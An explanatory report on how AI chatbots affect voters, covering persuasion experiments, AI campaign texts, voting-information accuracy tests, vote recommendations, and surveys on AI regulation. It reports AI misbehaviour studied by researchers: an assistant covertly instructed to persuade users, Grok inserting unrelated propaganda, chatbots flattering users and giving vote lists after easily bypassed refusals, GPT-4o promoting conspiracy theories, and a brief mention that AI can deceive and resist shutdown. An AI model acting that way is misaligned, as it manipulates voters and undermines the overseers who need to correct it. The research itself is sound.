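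The calculation also assumes that a conversation persuades people as much in daily life as in an experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how effective a persuasive video would be as a YouTube advertisement, compared with its effect in their survey. The median estimate was 14% of the survey effect, with a range of 1% to 60%.

This matters for the estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The estimate assumes that advertisements keep only 1% of their effect outside the survey, the experts' lowest figure, while chatbots keep all of theirs. With the experts' median figure of 14%, advertisements would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than chatbots even if chatbots kept their full effect.

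### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI systems to exchange text messages with voters. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter responds, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. Convos, a company that sells such a system, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. By July 2026, it had reached about half of its target of 100 campaigns.

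Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10% of recipients respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which would mean that 0.5 to 2% of recipients have a long conversation. The company also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per hundred. If 1% of likely Trump voters had a conversation as effective as those in Lin's experiment, the average shift across the whole group would be about 0.01 points.

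The companies' figures only count conversations, so they don't measure whether anybody changed their vote. To measure that, a campaign would have to withhold the texts from a random group of voters and compare the groups afterwards. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that early research suggests AI campaign texts can work, but success in a paid survey would not show that AI persuades people by text. Experiments on ordinary texts have found modest effects on turnout. In one experiment, described by Northeastern Global News (2026), messages encouraging early voting led people to vote sooner but did not raise turnout.

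Campaigns may value the replies for other reasons. The systems record what voters care about, which can help a campaign choose its messages. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who describes himself as "pretty against AI", told CBS News that he used the systems to help people feel that his campaign was listening.

Voters may not know that they are talking to an AI. NPR reports that North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose this in the first message. Deseret News (2026) reports that Utah requires disclosure of AI in political advertisements, but that there was no federal policy as of May 2026. Disclosure may do little to reduce persuasion, since in the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it described itself as an AI or as a human.

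### Persuasion by an everyday assistant

Nobody would need to recruit people to talk to an assistant they already use every day. A company could instruct its chatbot, quietly or clumsily, to favour one side. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion between June and October 2026. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.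 The other two groups had a normal assistant, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The effects on support for a payment of $1,500 a month were about 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point effect could easily be due to chance, since its range of uncertainty runs from −1.6 to +3.7 points.

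The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen the subject partly because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, but by the end 40% had still not seen it mentioned.

The estimated effect was small even among people who received the arguments because of the hidden instruction, at 0.068 standard deviations. Their conversations included a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversations. These results suggest that even the modest scaling calculation may be too generous. It assumes that 60% of people hear the message and that a third of the effect of an open conversation lasts, which gives an average effect of about 0.07 standard deviations, twice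 the observed effect.

The tenfold difference is partly due to timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while people may have encountered the hidden arguments weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations in the last 24 hours had offered an opening to bring up basic income, the hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

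Participants with the secretly persuasive assistant were also slightly more likely to call it biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users. Outsiders could detect the change by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

The result is reassuring, but it covers only one method and one issue. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, and post-training it for persuasion might have moved opinions more. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, where people's views are firmer. Their participants had used the assistant for only a few weeks and knew they were in a study.

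People could also bring up politics themselves, which would give a biased assistant a better chance to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. The share of people who had such conversations is likely to be higher. At the average rate, someone who has 100 conversations a month would discuss elections or voting about once every two months.

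## Do chatbots leave voters better or worse informed?

People who ask a chatbot about a well-known political issue seem to learn about as much as they would from searching the web. Chatbots are less reliable on local details, such as registration deadlines or who is running in a particular district. Many may also share a slight political lean, and nobody knows how years of exposure to it would affect public opinion.

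Unlike the models in most persuasion experiments, the chatbots that voters ordinarily use seldom have instructions to argue for one side.

### Who asked chatbots about the 2026 midterms

In mid-October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the coming elections, according to a Pew survey of 5,273 people (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Other surveys give higher figures. In May, 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

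The surveys used different questions. Pew asked about chatbots and one particular election, while the two-in-five figure may include people who used AI before an earlier election or read an AI summary above their search results.

In *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of the 427 chatbot users wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard. Another 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of Americans said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

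Records of real conversations also show that people mostly want facts or practical help. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5 and 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political, and that users asked for facts much more often than for judgements (reported in Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that users were looking for information, writing or working on documents in 89.5% of their political messages.

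### Wrong answers about voting

In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, asked each of six models 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Of the English answers, 12% were outdated or wrong. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline.

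| Accurate and complete answers | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

These rates probably overstate how often an average voter would encounter errors, because the researchers chose states with recent changes to their election rules or a history of disputes. They also asked each question only once, and they accessed every model except Meta's through a developer interface that may lack some of the public product's safeguards. These limitations are less likely to explain the gap between English and Spanish, which appeared in all six models.

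The models did much better with false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions about subjects such as voting by noncitizens, no model endorsed the misleading claim more than 4% of the time.

In October, the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran a second test, covering seven chatbots, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the results in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to make a mistake such as missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used the developers' interface.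 The testers replied that they had compared Claude's answers there with those on its website and found them similar.

Chatbots did worst when the answer depended on a voter's address. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan 2026) reports what happened when the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not say which congressional district the address was in, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, so only about 41% of all the guides gave the correct district. Some errors came from other AI-generated material. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, for example, ChatGPT repeated a mistake from a largely AI-written site.

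Other testers reported both much better and much worse results. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, according to Bode and Groome. The company Forum AI said that 90% of chatbots' answers about elections had failed its test, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). But Forum AI asked about politics more broadly, and it failed answers for bias or poor choice of sources as well as for inaccuracy. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. The results of such tests depend heavily on what the testers ask and how strictly they mark.

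None of these tests measured what voters did with the answers. An error does harm only if the voter believes it and would otherwise have got the fact right.

### Advice on whom to vote for

Chatbots usually decline to recommend candidates, but the refusals are easy to get around. NPR tested five chatbots on races in New York, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five refused at first. After two or three more messages, often including a claim to be in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but not to the independent. Gemini gave no list to anyone. OpenAI said the test was designed to provoke a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

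The lists followed the preferences the supposed voters had stated, so it isn't clear they would have done harm. Voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, exist to match voters to parties. They mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics. A chatbot could reach people who would never fill in a questionnaire.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested how well a chatbot recommends parties to voters. For each of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the person's views on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how important each issue was to that person. Gemini then recommended a party. The researchers used experts' ratings of the parties to measure the distance between voter and party on each issue, multiplied each distance by the issue's importance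 to the voter, and added up the results. A lower total means a better match.

| Invented example | Voter's position (1–11) | Importance (1–5) | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Taxes and services | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Climate change | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Weighted distance | | | 17 | 15 |

In this example, Party B is the better match overall, although Party A is closer on the issue the voter cares about most.

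For a slim majority of the German voters, Gemini chose a party that matched their views better than the one they had voted for. The benefit was larger among people with little education or little interest in politics. This is encouraging because the shortcuts Lau and Redlawsk studied helped experts but hindered novices.

However, almost any method that considers only these three issues should beat real votes on them, because voters also care about other things. A stricter test is how often Gemini recommended the same party as the formula, which it did for just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. It may have given too much weight to a voter's most important issue, which would favour Party A in the example. But Atkinson and Saproza stress that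 the cause of such a bias is extremely difficult to trace, whereas the makers of voting advice applications normally publish their formulas.

Real voters also argue with chatbots and tell them what they think. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT and called it "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warned that a chatbot may pick out points that support what a user already thinks, and that the user would then leave more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world".

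### What people learn

The best evidence that people do learn something from chatbots comes from Britain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* introduces randomised experiments by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the institute. Some of the 2,858 participants researched political issues by talking to a chatbot, while others searched the web. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about the same amount. The result held across the issues, models and instructions the researchers tried.

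Up to 13% of eligible British voters used conversational AI during the 2024 general election, according to the same research, cited in *Polistemics* (2026). In the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, ChatGPT-4o answered 78% of questions about that election correctly. People can evidently learn from a source that makes mistakes, as long as it is right more often than they are.

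The comparison with web search matters because many people would otherwise use search. But the experiment doesn't show that chatbots are as good as search for everything. There is plenty of reliable writing on national issues, but few sites cover a county's ballot, and chatbots made many of their worst errors on that subject. The researchers also gave people a topic to look into, whereas somebody who never asks about politics learns nothing about it from a chatbot. Prior's work on cable television suggests that a new source of information mainly helps people who want it. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) similarly concludes that users' engagement and their confidence in dealing with politics matter more for learning than the chatbot's explanations.

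### Conspiracy theories and hostile conversations

Chatbots can also correct some firmly held false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the chatbot's claims and found one misleading and none false.

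Later experiments tested why this works. The effect largely disappeared when researchers told the model to persuade without facts or evidence. The effect was about the same size whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. These results fit Coppock's finding that people move towards the evidence they see, and suggest that earlier attempts at debunking often failed because nobody had time to answer each believer's own reasons.

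The same technique can spread conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that people were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. The benefit therefore depends on the operator's instructions. An ordinary assistant also may not challenge a false belief unless the user asks about it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on all of these studies, so independent tests would strengthen the evidence.

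AI can also make political arguments between people less hostile. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes an experiment in which people who disagreed about gun control discussed it online. An AI assistant sometimes suggested more considerate wording before a person sent a message, and the person could accept, edit or ignore the suggestion. The conversations improved and participants became more willing to respect the other side's right to its views, but their opinions on guns did not change.

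### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

Knowledge tests work only for questions with correct answers, so researchers need another standard to judge a chatbot's influence on policy opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it and question experts. If chatbots move opinions in the same direction as this process, their influence is less worrying.

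The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the others covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked for their views on a group of related proposals. Three-quarters then discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, instructed to act as a discussion partner. The rest talked to a model about travel. Everyone then gave their views again. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

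About 44% of people who discussed a proposal said that the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, whereas the 9 to 12 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues found for models told to persuade are net shifts in one direction. If 55 people in 100 move up by one point and 45 move down by one, the average movement is one point, but the group's average rises by only 0.1. People also rarely give exactly the same answer twice, even without a conversation. The chatbots' net influence was therefore considerably smaller than that of models told to persuade.

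Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original deliberative poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with chatbots. The relationship was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 for general politics and p = 0.01 for chatbots). People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern.

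A p-value indicates how easily chance could produce a pattern, not how strong the pattern is. With roughly 30 proposals in each set, an ordinary correlation test would give these p-values if the correlation were about 0.4. The deliberative polls would then account for less than a fifth of the variation in the chatbots' effects. This estimate is rough, and random error in both sets of results probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. But opinions on many proposals must have shifted differently in the two settings.

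| Change after discussion (points out of 10) | Chatbots | Deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | +0.03 | −0.31 |
| Spread of opinions, general politics | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Conversations with chatbots also left the gap between the parties unchanged, whereas the deliberative polls narrowed it. The spread of opinions (standard deviation) grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, but this growth did not differ significantly from that in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, which a fellow citizen from the other party is less likely to do. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

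The experiment is reasonable evidence that these models were not moving opinion in a direction that informed citizens would generally reject, but it can't show that their influence was legitimate. A chatbot could use false reasons or flattery to move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll. The two could also share a bias, since a poll's expert-prepared reading material and a model's training text may favour the same arguments. Participants in a deliberative poll also know what they have joined and can see who chose the material, while a company can change its chatbot without telling anyone. Hewitt and colleagues call agreement a first indication that influence is acceptable, and warn developers against training models to match the polls.

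### A small lean shared by millions

A chatbot's influence could be too small to notice in one conversation and still matter if it pushed millions of people the same way. Voters' errors cancel out only when they go in different directions, and the six models in *DeliberationBench* had very similar effects on opinion. Someone who switches from one chatbot to another may therefore get much the same push.

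Suppose, using invented figures, that half of voters regularly use chatbots and that a political lean shared by the chatbots eventually makes 1% of those users switch from one candidate to the other. Then 0.5% of voters would switch, and the margin would change by one percentage point. That is more than Trump's 2016 margin in Michigan, Pennsylvania or Wisconsin. If the lean reached only the 8% who use chatbots for election information, the margin would change by 0.16 points.

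Most leading chatbots seem to lean left when they write about American politics. In Forum AI's test in May 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok mostly leaned right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). But the lean of a chatbot's answers may not predict which parties it recommends. A version of Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD too often in Germany.

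People can notice the lean when researchers ask them to look for it. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant. Asking the models to be neutral reduced it. These ratings don't show that the answers were inaccurate, because a correct answer can look slanted when the facts favour one side. They also don't show that people notice a lean in everyday use, when they are focused on their question. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion made users only slightly more likely to call their assistant biased.

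That experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a slight lean has much effect, since even deliberate persuasion barely moved opinions. An unintended lean should have even less effect on any single issue, but it can affect every political subject a person raises, and for years instead of weeks. Its effect would also be hard to detect once nearly everybody used similar chatbots, because researchers would have no comparable group of non-users. They could still randomly assign volunteers to assistants with different leans and track the volunteers' opinions for a year or more.

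## What does the public know about AI, and how firm are its views?

Pollsters with very different interests have found that most Americans want the government to regulate AI more. But Americans' views on particular measures are weaker, few put AI first when they vote, and many are wrong or unsure about basic facts. Voters are better placed to control where companies build data centres than how they develop advanced AI.

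### What people know

In February 2026, 48% of American adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). But people can hear a lot about AI without learning anything accurate. Pew also asked its 5,119 respondents an open-ended question about what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common answer was chatbots (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%) and generative AI or language models (6%). None of these answers is wrong, but someone who pictures a chatbot may be thinking of a tool that answers questions, while much of the argument about AI policy concerns systems that act on their own.

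The most detailed test of what the public knows about AI is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an interested party, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The survey asked whether AI could already do various things, would be able to do them later, or never would. On the 16 questions, 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer.

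The survey calls the middle group's knowledge "moderate", which is generous because guessing could produce similar scores. If each question is a yes-or-no choice about whether AI can do something now, a person guessing at random would average 8 right answers and have a 60% chance of scoring 8 or more. They would score 12 or more only about 4% of the time, so most of the top group do know something. Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Some of the marking is disputable because it treats AI's inability to feel genuine emotions as a settled fact.

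Claims of expertise were unreliable. People who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI tended to share the views of people with low scores.

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in ten years. 34% said AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37% expected it to be better in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. Forecasts aren't knowledge, but these small differences suggest that many people judge AI policy as if the technology had almost stopped improving.

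Many Americans also seem to be mistaken about who is ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called the two equal, and 33% were not sure. The strongest public models are American, so the most popular answer is probably wrong, although "more advanced" could refer to robots or the number of engineers. Chatbot users were less often unsure than non-users (28% compared with 38%), but 36% of both groups said China.

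### What people want

Many people will agree that a new technology needs regulating if they don't have to give anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, therefore had people choose between proposals. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people online, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in their aim (strengthening people's safety or technological innovation), who would develop the rules (governments or technology firms), and where the rules would apply (nationally or internationally). For example, someone might have to choose between a national government rule for safety and an international code, written by firms, to promote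 innovation.

The researchers couldn't tell from one such choice which feature mattered. But because the features varied independently, they could compare all the proposals aimed at safety with all those aimed at innovation, and the other features would balance out. This design is called a conjoint experiment.

People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 points. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

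The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When one promised safety and the other innovation, the results imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time, a gap of about 21 points. People also chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, a gap of about 12 points, though the random design keeps this habit from biasing the results. Coming first helped a proposal about half as much as promising safety did, and about twice as much as either of the other features, so opinions on who should govern AI, and at what level, can't be very strong on average.

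| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
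| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |

The survey also had three factual questions, including one that asked people to recognise Anthropic as an AI company. The roughly 23% of respondents who got all three right preferred safety about as much as everyone else did, but were keener on government control. After adjusting for age, education and income, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 79% of high scorers and 48% of low scorers thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. These results count against the idea that the public wants regulation because it is ignorant, though informed people may also differ from others in their values.

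The institute's survey also found that nearly three-quarters of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. As a campaigning organisation, the institute has an obvious reason to ask questions that produce such answers. But YouGov found similar support for regulation, with 75% wanting more, including 48% who wanted much more, and only 4% wanting less. This supports the institute's first finding but not its second, because a pause is a far more drastic step than more regulation.

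### How firm these views are

People are much less certain about specific measures. Only 11% of YouGov's respondents were unsure whether AI needed more or less regulation, but 30% were unsure whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. Another 31% were in favour of blocking them and 40% were against.

The Future of Life Institute's respondents also supported approaches that are hard to combine. Their three favourites were heavily regulated development, regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software. Companies need approval to sell a drug, but they can release most software without it. Among low scorers, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. Many respondents seem to have been expressing concern rather than choosing a policy.

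Small changes in a question can also shift the answers a lot. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a Stockton University poll that asked New Jersey voters about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. The answers are consistent, since people can accept that the country needs something and still not want to live beside it, but a campaigner could quote whichever figure suited them.

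Neither the experiment nor YouGov's general question required people to weigh regulation against its possible drawbacks, for example by choosing between a safety rule and a medicine arriving five years sooner. In the institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 60% said the same of competing with other countries, so opponents of regulation might stress that it could hinder both.

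There is little evidence on how these views have changed over time. Concern about AI's effects on the environment grew in the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). The institute's survey and YouGov's, conducted six months apart, both found about three-quarters in favour of stronger regulation, though they worded their questions differently. But Converse found that a total can stay stable even when some people answer at random each time. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions again, and Lundgren and Tallberg questioned their respondents only once.

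### How much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms

AI reached the November 2026 elections mainly through data centres, and estimates of how much they mattered range from 3% of voters to 57%.

| Survey | What it measured | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
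| TrueDot, with a yes-or-no question first | Candidates' positions influenced their vote | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centres were the most important issue | 3% |

Lundry reports all of these except the October poll, which comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). TrueDot's figures of 57% and 33% come from an experiment on 1,952 registered voters. Half had to say how much data centres had influenced their vote. The others could first say that data centres hadn't influenced it at all, and the share claiming an influence fell by 24 points. OpenAI, which needs data centres, paid for this survey, but NBC's October poll also found that 3% named data centres as the most important issue.

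The exit poll's 56% is also less impressive next to its other results. On the same question, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. The low and high figures can both be right if data centres mattered somewhat to many voters but were the top issue for very few.

When people voted directly on data centres, the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of 47 local votes across ten states, with 73% of all votes cast. But this opposition was only partly about AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harm from AI.

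It is unclear whether the issue decided any major race. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres benefited Democratic candidates, because most voters who opposed them backed Democrats. But many of those voters would have backed Democrats anyway. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. This is also weak evidence, since candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to advertise on the subject.

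### Whether the parties send distinct signals

The parties gave voters clearer signals about data centres than about AI itself. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The campaign group Climate Power says an exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026).

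Even on data centres, the contrast between the parties was blurred. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community, but so did 62% of Republicans, which gave Republican candidates good reason to oppose them too. Reason magazine describes President Trump as perhaps the only national politician who has praised data centres.

On AI policy more broadly, 51% of adults said in July 2026 that they agreed with neither party, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Some may know both parties' positions and dislike them, while others may not know them. Asking people where each party stands on AI regulation, as the ANES does for older issues, would distinguish the two groups.

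Ordinary party supporters haven't divided much either. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Democrats and Republicans in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology had little effect on people's choices. One clear difference is that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats think it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center.

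Because there is no party split on AI, hostility between the parties has so far had less chance to distort people's views on it. But voters also can't infer much from a candidate's party about what the candidate would do. If the parties' leaders do move apart, many supporters will probably adopt their party's position, as Lenz found they did on Social Security.

### Ignored concern or weak opinion

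One could read this evidence as showing a stable public demand for AI regulation that lawmakers ignore. Large majorities want more regulation, better-informed people want it at least as much as others, and the preference for safety holds in countries as different as Brazil and Germany. Yet two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News (2026). Only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

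The same evidence could also mean that public opinion is weak and that a well-funded campaign could change it. People support incompatible policies and have not had to weigh the costs, and hardly any rank AI as their top issue. A campaign could tell them that regulation would delay cures and help China, which many already believe is ahead in AI. If so, the congressional staff have judged voters correctly.

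Each reading fits a different kind of question. In an experiment described earlier, a short advertisement raised support for a tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points. If an advertisement reached everybody and cut support for more AI regulation by that much, about 61% would still be in favour. Support for blocking state laws trails opposition by nine points, and a shift of the same size would put it ahead. Real campaigns reach far fewer people and have smaller effects, but the comparison suggests that opponents of regulation would gain more by fighting over its details than by arguing against it in general.

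### Which conditions for control hold

Voters who know little can still control a government under the conditions set out earlier. Those conditions hold much better for local data centres than for the development of advanced AI.

| Condition | Local data centres | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| People feel the results before the next election and know who is responsible | Mostly | Seldom |
| Voters' mistakes cancel out | Unclear | Doubtful |
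| Voters can see who is behind an endorsement | Partly | Partly |
| The parties offer different policies, and voters know which is which | Partly | Mostly not |
| People who follow the issue share the public's interests | Mostly | Partly |
| A new government can repair the damage | Often | Perhaps not |

In February 2026, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents forced a vote, and in November about 80% of voters chose to overturn the decision. In June, few Americans had said they knew a lot about data centres, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), but Wilmington's voters needed to know only what the council had done and whether they wanted data centres nearby.

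Voters rarely have such a simple test for advanced AI. A government that skips safety checks may get faster growth before the election and an accident after it. If a government does require checks and they prevent an accident, voters see nothing happen and have no particular reason to reward anyone. Job losses are easier to notice, but workers may not be able to tell whether AI, a recession or a trade policy caused them.

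Mistakes about AI also don't seem to be independent. Three-quarters of the people who named a leader in the AI race chose China, but only about half would have if they had been guessing separately. Pew Research Center found a lean toward China in both parties, with 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans naming it. People may have absorbed this belief from repeated warnings about Chinese competition, though Pew did not ask why they held it. The error matters for policy because someone who thinks the United States is behind has a reason to oppose rules that would slow its companies down.

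Endorsements can still be useful when experts disagree. California voters in 1988 learned something from seeing insurers and consumer campaigners back different propositions, because they knew what each group wanted. Experts on AI disagree about how dangerous it is and how soon the dangers might arise, and their interests are harder to read. Some work for the companies that would have to obey the rules, and others work for groups that campaign against those companies. A voter could reasonably give extra weight to support from both camps, or to a company's support for a rule that would cost it money.

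When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, people who scored low on knowledge of AI most often chose the technology companies developing it, while high scorers most often chose international scientific organisations.

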